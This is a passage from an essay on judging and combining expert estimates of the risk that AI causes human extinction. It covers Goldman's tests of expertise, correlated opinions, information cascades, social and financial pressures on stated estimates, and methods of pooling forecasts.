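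Those researchers do agree to some extent that the risk isn't negligible, since about three-quarters of them gave a probability of at least 1%. But an outsider who wants to know whether it is 1% or 25% has to choose which experts to believe.

Goldman compares her position to that of a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do a similar job for experts:

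- the arguments they give
- how many other experts agree with them
- what qualified people think of their expertise, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

An expert in Goldman's strong sense has many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and can answer new ones. In a weaker sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and how others interpret it, even if her own conclusions are wrong. Many people are experts on AI extinction in the weaker sense, but nobody can show that they are experts in the strong sense, because the main question has no known answer to check theirs against.

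A layperson often can't judge an expert's arguments because they depend on facts she can't check. She can still notice whether each expert answers the other's points. If one answers them all and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, which a practised debater can produce on any subject. The test also favours whoever has spent more time on the debate. Yudkowsky has been answering objections for over twenty years, but a biologist who doubts that AI could kill everyone could be right about the biology even if she has spent only an afternoon on the question.

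Credentials do little to help choose a side here. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree about extinction, yet they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. The award shows that all three know how to build neural networks, but its judges weren't assessing their views on extinction.

Evidence about interests is easier for an outsider to find, and interests can matter a lot. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Staff at AI companies have money at stake in AI's success, which might lead them to play down the danger, but talk of AI's enormous power might also help attract investors. Safety researchers depend on funders who think the danger is real.

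Actions that go against people's interests are better evidence of their beliefs than statements that serve those interests. Singal reports that OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. The decision presumably cost the company money, so it is fairly good evidence that the concern was sincere. But the decision was about an existing model, and it doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI thinks a superintelligence would do.

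Looking for bias can easily become an excuse to ignore people. A review in The Philosopher of Nathan Ballantyne's work reports his point that you may tend to see others as biased because you are biased toward overlooking your own biases. The woman who estimates 60% should therefore ask what she would lose by changing her mind, such as friends or a job, before she asks what the people who estimate 5% would lose by changing theirs.

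Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson in 2000 couldn't have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to check. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, outsiders can tell that she knows something, even if they don't understand her methods. Nobody can build that kind of record by forecasting human extinction.

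Predictions about AI progress can be checked, and both sides use them. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of thinking, with each new version of GPT since 2019, that AI was unlikely to get more intelligent. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), quotes with approval the writer Casey Mock's claim that the predictions of people who fear AI doom have been "nearly without exception, wrong". In each case an opponent chose the examples, much as Garfinkel did with Yudkowsky's early forecasts. To compare two people fairly, an outsider would need all their predictions on the same questions, with probabilities, and hardly anyone has kept such a record.

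Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same cognitive biases. If he is right, the woman has less reason to defer to experts, but no more reason to keep her 60%, because her judgement would be no better than theirs. The forecasting tournaments also suggest that he underestimates some people, at least on short-term questions.

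### Expert in what?

In Marginal Revolution's *Who are the real AI experts?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that people have been consulting the wrong experts. Some scholars study how destructive actions spread through a society and an economy, and he hasn't seen a flood of them resigning to warn the world about AI. He writes that perhaps they are used to living with serious risks.

Their silence is weak evidence, because we would expect it if most of them had never looked into superintelligence. It is also consistent with their having looked and found little to fear, but Cowen gives no reason to think the second explanation is more likely. He is right, though, that knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone an expert on how societies respond to a threat. An estimate of the probability of extinction depends on at least four questions, and different people know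 about each.

- **Will anyone build superintelligence?** Machine learning researchers, chip engineers and people who forecast technology know most about this.
- **Will its goals be under control?** This is the subject of alignment research, and it also takes knowledge of how training works.
- **Could it kill everyone?** The answer depends on biology, weapons and computer security, and on how well societies recover from disasters.
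- **Would people stop it in time?** Historians, political scientists and officials who have regulated dangerous technologies have the most relevant experience.

Even people who work on AI know different parts of it. In Field's survey, 58% of respondents knew at most the name of scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The handful of safety researchers in his sample knew such ideas well but were less familiar with some machine learning concepts. They were also more likely than the academics and engineers to think existing methods could produce AGI, a claim that only 27% of the whole sample accepted.

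A layperson who defers to machine learning researchers on everything will take their word on whether governments would react to a near miss, though most of these researchers have no special knowledge of that subject. A layperson can make the same mistake with safety researchers. Mock's main complaint about people who fear AI doom is that they treat politicians as predictable and responsive to careful arguments, and overlook spite, impulsiveness and petty rivalries. That is a reason not to defer to such people about politics, but it has no bearing on whether they are right about alignment. It also doesn't show that the risk is lower, since impulsive politicians might be worse at stopping a dangerous system.

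Sometimes a person has good reason to defer only partly, even to the right specialists. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) treats the spread of AGI through the economy as a separate question, and acknowledges that economists insist new technology spreads slowly. It still gives a 25% chance that the spread takes less than three years, because an AI, unlike the past technologies economists know about, might be very good at speeding up its own adoption.

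### Deferring one step at a time

The woman can defer separately on each question by breaking her 60% into steps, finding out what the relevant specialists think about each one, and deciding how much weight to give them. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have happened. The figures are invented, and for simplicity the specialists' answers multiply to 5%, the estimate of the people she met. She is a software engineer, so she gives the specialists 50% of the weight on the two technical steps and 80% on the others.

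| Step | Her estimate | Specialists' estimate | Weight on specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence | 90% | 80% | 50% | 85% |
| Its goals are dangerously wrong | 90% | 25% | 50% | 57.5% |
| It is able to kill everyone | 95% | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 78% | 50% | 80% | 55.6% |
| All four | 60% | 5% | | 16% |

She ends up at 16%, about half of the 32.5% she would get by averaging the totals. Part of the difference comes from giving specialists more weight on the last two steps. But even with equal weights throughout, the step-by-step method would give only 23%.

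The rest of the gap depends on how she interprets the disagreement. Suppose the same people answered all four questions, and one basic disagreement about AI explains all their differences with her. If someone then built superintelligence and its goals were dangerously wrong, a combination she had considered 81% likely and they had considered 20% likely, she would have reason to give her own view a weight of about 80% instead of 50% on the remaining steps. Adjusting the weights this way at every step brings the total back to 32.5%, so in this case she should average the totals.

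If different people answered each question, the alignment researchers' mistakes on the first two give her no reason to trust the biologists who answered the third any less, so it makes sense to defer step by step. In practice, the truth is probably somewhere in between. The "tool" and "agent" groups in Field's survey suggest one basic disagreement, but he surveyed people who work on AI, not virologists or historians.

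She also has to ask the specialists the right question. A political scientist who thinks superintelligence is fantasy may say that governments would easily cope with AI, but he is thinking of chatbots. His answer is useful only if he first assumes that a dangerous superintelligence exists. Overall estimates of the risk can mislead in a similar way. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay points out that some forecasters may be optimistic because they expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Their low estimates would then not show that restrictions are unnecessary.

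### Counting the same opinion twice

Agreement among experts is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to believe him than the guru alone does.

He shows this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim that AI is dangerous, and suppose that first X and then Y tells her that it is. Their combined evidence multiplies her odds on H by

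P(X says so, if H) / P(X says so, if not H) × P(Y agrees with X, if H) / P(Y agrees with X, if not H)

Suppose X is three times as likely to call AI dangerous if it is dangerous as if it isn't. Y doesn't always agree with X, but he agrees 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. The ratio of his chance of agreeing when X is right to his chance of agreeing when X is wrong is 0.80/0.80 = 1, so his agreement adds no evidence. Someone who started with a 10% probability that AI is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to 3 to 9, or 25%, after hearing both call it dangerous, the same as after hearing X alone.

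Y could add evidence by checking X's reasons and being willing to reject them. If he would agree 80% of the time when X is right but only 40% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement doubles the odds that she is right, to 6 to 9, or 40%. He can read X's work and build on it, as long as he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may assume experts form their opinions independently and count how many hold each view. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field often take their views from the same third person. This is true of AI risk, where many people on both sides learned the arguments from the same few writers. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* adds that any number of experts may share the same cognitive biases, which would lead them to make the same errors even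 if they never read each other's work.

People who defer can also cause double counting without meaning to. In an example from the discussion of Lewis's essay, Adam's estimate is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%. Beatrice defers to Adam as a peer, averages the two numbers and announces 60%. Then Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%, hears Adam's 80% and Beatrice's 60%, and averages all three to get 60%, but the average of the three original estimates is about 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's estimate one and a half times, because Beatrice's 60% already gave it half the weight. If Charlie announces his 60%, the next person to average it in will count Adam's estimate again.

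The formula already applied to language models gives a rough idea of how much a group's opinion is worth. Suppose n people make estimates with equally large errors, and each pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of a single person's error, which measures how widely it tends to scatter, is σ². The variance of the group's average error is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging m independent people would give σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent people the group is worth, known as its effective sample size:

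m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 people count as 100/30.7, or about three, independent people. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is 3.3. Ten thousand would still count as about three, so one person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add more information than the extra 9,900.

This changes how far the woman should move. Suppose she meets nine people at 5% whose errors are independent of hers. If their errors are also independent of one another's, equal weighting takes her to 10.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the nine count as about 2.6 people, and she should move only to 20%. If they all got their 5% from one person, they count as one, and she should move only to 32.5%. Even a thousand people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 would only bring her down to 18%.

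As with the language models, close agreement doesn't show how correlated the experts' estimates are, since independent experts might agree because they are all right. She can ask how each of them arrived at 5%, and whether they had heard the others' numbers first. She should ask the same about her own 60%. If most of it comes from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, it isn't an independent estimate either.

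### Why not just defer to everyone

If everyone deferred completely, an error in a widely shared estimate would survive, because the people who might have noticed it would have replaced their own judgement with the consensus. New ideas would suffer too, since they usually start with only one supporter. The defender of modesty credits Yudkowsky's circle with being right about AI early on, but its members didn't defer to the experts of the time.

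A commenter on Lewis's essay tried to measure this cost with a simulation of a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. People guess one at a time, and everyone follows the same rule:

guess = D × (average of earlier guesses) + (1 − D) × (own observation)

In an unpublished model of a crowd guessing a cow's weight, the crowd took longer to reach the right weight as people deferred more, because each guess included less new information. Individuals did best when everyone deferred about 78%. If the rest of the crowd deferred less than that, anyone could guess more accurately by copying the average instead of looking at the cow, but only because others were still looking. The 78% figure depends on the model's particular assumptions, so it is not a guide to how much to defer about AI, but the conflict between what helps one guesser and what helps the crowd is probably real.

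The usual solution is for each person to keep two estimates. She publishes her independent impression, so that others can combine it with their own without counting anyone twice. For her own decisions, she uses her all-things-considered estimate, which also takes other people's views into account. If the people guessing the cow's weight at the fair announced only their independent guesses, everyone could privately use the average, and the average would keep improving. Daoust makes a related argument about juries in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, which is that when people with limited abilities cooperate, it can be reasonable for them not to regard their own standards as among the best available. A juror can therefore cast a useful vote even if she doubts that she is the best judge in the room.

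One contributor to the discussion of Lewis's essay separates three numbers instead of two. Suppose the woman's argument, taken at face value, gives 75%. She lowers this to 60% after allowing for mistakes in the argument and for base rates, and to 20% after taking other people's views into account. She should publish the 60% as her independent impression, because it includes all her own doubts but nobody else's opinion. Publishing the 75% would mislead people about how sure she is, and publishing the 20% would repeat their own views back to them.

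It's better still to publish both the 60% and the 20%, clearly labelled, as Hinton did with his two figures in 2024. Giving only the lower number makes double counting likely, and giving only the higher one can make a person sound more certain than she is.

Publishing impressions stops each round of deference from making them less independent, but people who have read the same books will still share some errors.

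She can also keep working on the idea even if her all-things-considered estimate is low. People on Lewis's side of the argument accept that it can be worth working as if an unpopular impression were right, because the work might turn up something important. She could spend years studying how trained systems acquire goals because of an argument that persuades her and few others, and still use 20% when she decides how to vote or whether to save for retirement.

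## How social pressure moves estimates

Separating an independent impression from an all-things-considered estimate helps other people only if people report their numbers honestly. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 30% might tell a journalist 5%, because 30% sounds unhinged, and tell her friends 50%, because they would think less of her for saying anything lower. Social pressure can also change what she believes or affect whether she works in the field. Some of these pressures raise estimates, some lower them, and several can do either.

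### Sensible people who ignore their own evidence

A group can settle on a wrong answer even if nobody in it minds looking foolish. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains that this can happen through an informational cascade, in which it makes sense for each person to copy the people before her regardless of her own evidence. For example, a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a paper should be more inclined to reject it, because he can't judge the paper perfectly himself.

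In their simplest model, people take turns choosing between two answers that start out equally likely. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer with probability p. She sees earlier choices but not the evidence behind them, and she tosses a coin if her information is evenly balanced.

Suppose someone asks seven researchers in turn whether advanced AI is dangerous, and each one's evidence is right 70% of the time. The first two have evidence of danger, and the other five have evidence of safety.

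| Researcher | Her own evidence | Her probability of danger | Her answer | Probability if everyone had shown their evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | danger | 70% | dangerous | 70% |
| 2 | danger | 84% | dangerous | 84% |
| 3 | safety | 57% | dangerous | 70% |
| 4 | safety | 57% | dangerous | 50% |
| 5 | safety | 57% | dangerous | 30% |
| 6 | safety | 57% | dangerous | 16% |
| 7 | safety | 57% | dangerous | 7% |

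The third researcher can work out the first researcher's evidence from the first answer, which multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3. She learns less from the second answer, because the second researcher would have tossed a coin if her evidence had pointed to safety. The second researcher would therefore have said "dangerous" 85% of the time if AI is dangerous and 65% of the time if it isn't. Together the two answers give odds of 7/3 × 85/65, or about 3 to 1. The third researcher's own evidence points to safety and multiplies these odds by 3/7, but that still leaves 1.3 to 1, or a 57% chance of danger, so she says "dangerous" too.

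The third researcher would have called AI dangerous even if her own evidence had been the opposite, so the fourth learns nothing from her opinion and has to make the same calculation she did. The same is true of each later researcher, so all seven call AI dangerous, although their combined evidence puts the probability that it is dangerous at 7%. This happens without anyone counting an opinion twice or making any other mistake.

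The chance that a long line of people ends up agreeing on the wrong answer is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which comes to about 25% when p is 70%. If 100 researchers showed one another their evidence instead, the majority of it would mislead them less than one time in 10,000.

A cascade can push estimates either way, depending on who happens to speak first. It also breaks easily, because it rests on little evidence. If the third researcher had published her evidence as well as her answer, the fourth's estimate would have been 36%, and he or she would have said "safe".

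The information cascade model fits yes-or-no acts, such as signing an open letter, better than it fits p(doom), because exact probabilities reveal more of what each person knows. If a researcher hears a colleague say 84% and then says 70%, others can tell that her own evidence points to a lower risk. Rounding brings back some of the problem, since people whose estimates differ slightly may all say "about 10%". *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a later review, concludes that watching other people can pool information efficiently or stop learning altogether. Nobody seems to have measured which of these has happened with AI risk, so any answer is a guess.

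### Agreeing with friends and sounding sensible to strangers

People also conform because they want to belong, or because their group punishes dissent. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that this kind of conformity becomes harder to change over time, whereas a little new information can end a cascade. This conformity moves estimates towards what the people nearby believe, so it raises them in an AI safety group and lowers them in a department whose members think extinction is science fiction. One forecaster admitted he felt uneasy about the pressure in his circle to accept Soares's case against multiplying steps, when he would have preferred to give some weight to both that case and Carlsmith's method.

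Fear of ridicule mostly leads people to understate the risk in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026 after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He warned of extinction and wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

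Several colleagues besides Hubinger backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote, speaking for himself and not the company, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts from nine researchers and executives who spoke up within 72 hours, including Coxon. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before joining Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

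If Coxon is right, the public statements of AI companies understate what their senior staff believe. But the evidence is all testimony, and nobody has published a senior researcher's private estimate alongside their public one. People who agreed with Coxon were also more likely to reply to him than people who thought he was exaggerating.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow down automated AI development, though Nolan doesn't say that it mentioned extinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same as Coxon, and thinks the difference this time was the size of the audience. A reader whose estimate jumped that week may have learned that some insiders are sincere, but she probably learned very little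 about AI.

Soares thinks timid phrasing also lowers the estimates of the people who hear it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners dismiss a warning if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. At one dinner he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

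Soares sees the same problem in SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. He questions why supporters who believed everyone might die would ask for paperwork. He thinks politicians noticed the mismatch and took the bill for ordinary industry regulation. A friend who helped draft it drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have avoided the governor's veto. Soares concedes that he and his friend could each fit the outcome to what they already thought.

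Soares's evidence that bluntness works comes from people he asked to endorse his book. Five of seven national security professionals praised it strongly. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it privately had agreed to do so publicly. Soares admits this sample is partly filtered, and he also uses the essay to ask readers to order the book.

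Another reason some of his friends doubt the official's remark is that politicians tell supporters what they want to hear. The same doubt applies to Coxon's private conversations, because a senior researcher talking to worried colleagues over lunch might sound more frightened than she is. The gap between public and private statements shows that people adjust what they say to their audience, but not which statement is closer to the truth.

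### Who joins and who stays

A group's average can be far from everyone else's without any member feeling pressure. Suppose 1,000 students read the same arguments about AI. Afterwards 100 of them put the risk at 50%, 300 put it at 10%, and 600 put it at 1%, for an average of 8.6%. The more worried they are, the more likely they are to take up safety work:

- half of those at 50%, or 50 people
- a tenth of those at 10%, or 30 people
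- a hundredth of those at 1%, or 6 people

The average estimate among these 86 people is (50 × 50% + 30 × 10% + 6 × 1%) / 86, or about 33%. Although they are all honest and reasoned for themselves, a visitor to their office would hear estimates almost four times as high, on average, as those of everyone who read the arguments.

Departures can push the other way. When someone resigns from an AI company in alarm, the average estimate among the remaining staff falls a little, even though none of them has changed their mind. A selection effect could also partly explain Marks's remark about senior staff. Anthropic presents itself as the company most concerned about safety, so the people who joined early and rose may have been unusually worried from the start. His remark also fits the explanation that they know more.

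### Money and careers

Many critics think AI companies gain when their technology sounds dangerous. Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that extinction warnings also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Richard Seymour says in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories about rogue AI also win press coverage and impress investors. Others suspect the companies of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals.

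The sums are large enough to tempt people. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was planning its own offering.

A warning can also cost a company money. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians used the researchers' statements to call for hearings and pauses, just when both companies needed to grow quickly. It argues that a marketing campaign that leads to a halt in building data centres is "a massive failure". That seems right about the likely effect on business, but the warnings could still have been intended as marketing.

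If the alarm is a sales pitch, staff should give higher numbers in public than in private, but Coxon describes senior people who sound less worried in public. His account isn't proof, but the critics have offered evidence only of a motive to exaggerate, not that staff sound more worried in public than in private.

Coxon's finances make him a better witness than most. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. But he still holds equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he might benefit if talk of all-powerful AI lifts the whole industry, or lose if it brings restrictions. Big Technology notes that people who speak out can expect podcast appearances, book deals and job offers, but adds that this doesn't invalidate what they say. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic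 employee, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. His statement is weaker evidence than Coxon's departure because nobody can offer him that trade.

Interests can also distort sincere beliefs. Jessica Taylor argued in 2019 that social and financial incentives favoured short timelines (early predicted dates for human-level AI). One of her examples was AI researchers' criticism of Gary Marcus, a public sceptic about deep learning, though one researcher she quoted replied that she had taken him slightly out of context. A bias towards short timelines would raise estimates of the probability of extinction by a near date.

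Taylor's critics answered that incentives pushed estimates in both directions. Long timelines were the respectable view among researchers in 2019, and those who remembered earlier collapses in funding feared being associated with hype. One critic said he could imagine an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. Six years later, a participant in the discussion wrote that she had badly underestimated AI's practical effects, and that its boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right about the direction. Taylor may have described the incentives accurately, but anyone who predicted slow progress because of them would have been wrong.

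### Conclusions that come with duties

Some people avoid the subject because they're afraid of what they would have to do if they took it seriously. The mathematician Timothy Gowers admits to this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about it. He wondered how he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years and did little about it. He compares this to his refusal, long ago, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat; he never did read it, and he continued to eat meat.

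He put off reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book for similar reasons, then finished it within 24 hours once somebody gave him a copy, and thought it was better than he had expected. He now calls his earlier objections "layer-1" arguments, meaning the ones people think of first, which already have well-known replies. He had raised them with Yudkowsky in January 2025, in a three-hour recorded conversation that was never released. One was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anybody.

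This kind of reluctance lowers estimates, mostly by keeping people from looking into the question. Gowers doesn't say that he lowered a number after weighing the evidence, and he still describes himself as very uncertain. His account is one person's memory of his own motives, but it is unflattering and he had little reason to invent it.

The same reluctance could keep a person's estimate high once they have accepted the duty. Jacob Tsimerman announced right after winning a Fields Medal in 2026 that he would leave mathematical research to work on AI safety. Nothing suggests that he has misjudged the risk, but someone who has given up that much would probably find it painful to conclude that the risk was small.

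### Two attempts to measure the effect

The evidence from the stories about Coxon, the dinner and Gowers is anecdotal. Two groups have measured how people's estimates change when they encounter the argument for AI risk, though neither could isolate the effect of social pressure.

The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* took place at a book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, partly with objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people anonymously chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and responses from 89 could be matched across both surveys.

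Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and six went down. The change depended on how much they already knew about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
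| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One person had heard nothing about the subject before. Before the talk, people's familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to their estimates. Newcomers should change their estimates most if they are learning from the arguments, which experts have already heard. But newcomers may also be the easiest for a confident speaker and a sympathetic crowd to sway. They became more sure of their answers after about an hour, too.

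Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt pressure to report higher numbers, which anonymity reduces but can't remove. No comparison group heard a different speaker or read the same case alone. Self-selection probably accounts for much of the 50.5% reported before the talk. Soares was also both the speaker and a co-author. The estimates of these 89 people rose, but the cause remains uncertain.

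In a 2024 poll, AI Impacts came closer to testing the effect of an argument alone. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that members of the American public gave a probability of extinction or disempowerment, read one short argument and answered again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

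Small changes in presentation mattered at least as much. When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument in an earlier round, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. People who chose from buttons marked with ranges gave lower initial estimates than people who used a slider or a text box. Nathan Young, who helped run the poll, suspects the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem socially acceptable.

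One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from bottom at raising estimates but third from top when people rated how compelling the arguments were. The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned a figure of 5%, was the worst at raising estimates. A reader suggested that participants had moved towards the experts' number, which would have meant a lower estimate for the median participant, who started at 11%.

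Grace calls the poll small and scrappy, and it had no live speaker or crowd. The Harvard rise was about five times as large, but an hour's discussion contains much more argument than a paragraph, and the two audiences had little in common. An experiment could separate the causes by randomly assigning people to hear the same talk alone at home or in a full hall.

### Correcting for pressure

Finding a bias in someone reduces what her opinion is worth as evidence. It doesn't make her conclusion false, and it has no bearing on an argument that other people can check for themselves. The effect on a listener who starts at 10% depends on how likely the speaker was to call AI dangerous in either case:

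| The speaker's situation | Says so if AI is dangerous | Says so if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Her employer rewards alarm | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Her colleagues ridicule alarm | 40% | 5% | 47% |

These inputs are invented, but they show how large the correction should be. A listener who started at 10%, moved to 25%, and then learned that the speaker's employer rewards alarm should drop back to 12%. She has no reason to go below 10%, as people do when they treat a motive for making a claim as proof that the claim is false.

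Forecasters find it harder to correct for social pressure on themselves than on other people. It helps if a forecaster writes down her estimate, with the date and her main reasons, before she asks anyone else for theirs. If her estimate later changes, she can check whether she has heard a new argument or has only been talking to different people.

Comparing anonymous estimates with signed ones from the same group can also show the effect of social pressure. Higher anonymous estimates would suggest that people fear ridicule for giving high numbers, while higher signed estimates would suggest that people benefit from sounding alarmed. An AI company could run this test by asking a randomly chosen half of its researchers to sign their answers and the rest to answer anonymously. The result would test Coxon's claim far better than more testimony could.

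A forecaster can also imagine that her friends all held the opposite view, and ask what she would say then. If she says 40% now and suspects she would say 10% among sceptics, much of what she considers her independent impression depends on her friends' views. People are bad at imagining this, so it may work better to spend time with sceptics, or to write out their case until they accept it as fair.

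Finally, she can look for people who lost something by dissenting, and find out what they lost. Coxon gave up shares in a company that may be worth $2 trillion, though after only four months in the job. A safety researcher who publicly lowered her estimate and lost friends or funding over it would deserve the same extra attention, but would be harder to find, because the press is less likely to report that an expert has become slightly less worried.

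## Combining everything into one estimate

By this stage a forecaster has her own impression, other people's estimates, and some idea of how far to trust each. She still has to combine them into one probability and revise it when new evidence appears.

### Ways to pool

Suppose five people put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 99%. Forecasters commonly combine estimates like these in one of three ways.

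- The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five: 160.1% ÷ 5 = 32%.
- The median is the middle answer, 10%.
- The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds. The odds are 1/999, 1/99, 1/9, 1 and 99, which multiply to 1/8,991. The fifth root is 0.162, and odds of 0.162 are a probability of 14%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds, gives the same answer.)

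The best way to combine the five estimates depends on why the five people disagree. The arithmetic mean is right if one of them has the correct view of AI and the forecaster can't tell which. She then gives each view a one-in-five chance, as in the formula for model uncertainty. The 99% estimate contributes almost 20 of the mean's 32 percentage points, and the three lowest estimates together contribute about two.

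The geometric mean suits a group who all looked at the same evidence and misjudged it by some factor, with errors in both directions. Jaime Sevilla recommends it in *When pooling forecasts, use the geometric mean of odds* (2021). One advantage is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling. If all five learn something that doubles their odds, the geometric mean is 24% either way, while the arithmetic mean is 37% if they update first and 48% if they pool first.

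AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute mostly report medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect. But a median ignores how far the other answers are from it. If the median is 10%, people who answered 50% and 99% could both lower their answers to 11% without changing it.

| | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five people | 32% | 10% | 14% |
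| Without the person at 99% | 15% | 5.5% | 3% |
| Without the person at 0.1% | 40% | 30% | 37% |
| 99% becomes 99.99% | 32% | 10% | 29% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a million | 32% | 10% | 4% |

With the geometric mean, it therefore matters whether a confident person means 99% or 99.99%, a difference that few people could defend. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled estimate 0%, however many people disagree, and if someone else answers 100%, the result is undefined. Answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 100%, as Kauk notes, and at least one in twenty was 0%. Pooling them requires replacing the zeros with some small number. If a twentieth of the answers are zeros, replacing them with one in a million instead of 0.1% lowers the pooled odds by a factor of 1.4.

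High answers raise the arithmetic mean more than the median. In the 2024 round, the top quarter of answers ranged from 25% to 100%, which made the mean nearly twice the median.

The geometric mean of odds can also give different totals depending on whether outcomes are pooled separately or together. Suppose one person gives 40% to extinction and 40% to a takeover with survivors, and another gives 1% to each. Pooling each outcome separately gives 7.6% for each, or about 15% in total. Pooling their totals of 80% and 2% gives 22%. The arithmetic mean gives 41% either way. Someone who wants the chance of extinction should pool estimates of extinction directly, rather than derive it from pooled estimates of other outcomes.

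### Pushing the result outwards

All three methods give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates. That answer can be too cautious when people know different things. Suppose two detectives both start at 50% on a suspect's guilt, and each finds a different clue that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Any average of their estimates is 80%, but the two clues together raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%.

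Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues recommend correcting for this in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). The correction, called extremizing, raises the pooled odds to some power d above 1:

extremized odds = (pooled odds)ᵈ

d should be 1 if everyone has the same evidence, and 2 for the detectives. With d at 1.5, the 14% estimate from the five people falls to 6%, because a d above 1 pushes estimates further from 50% and 14% is already below it.

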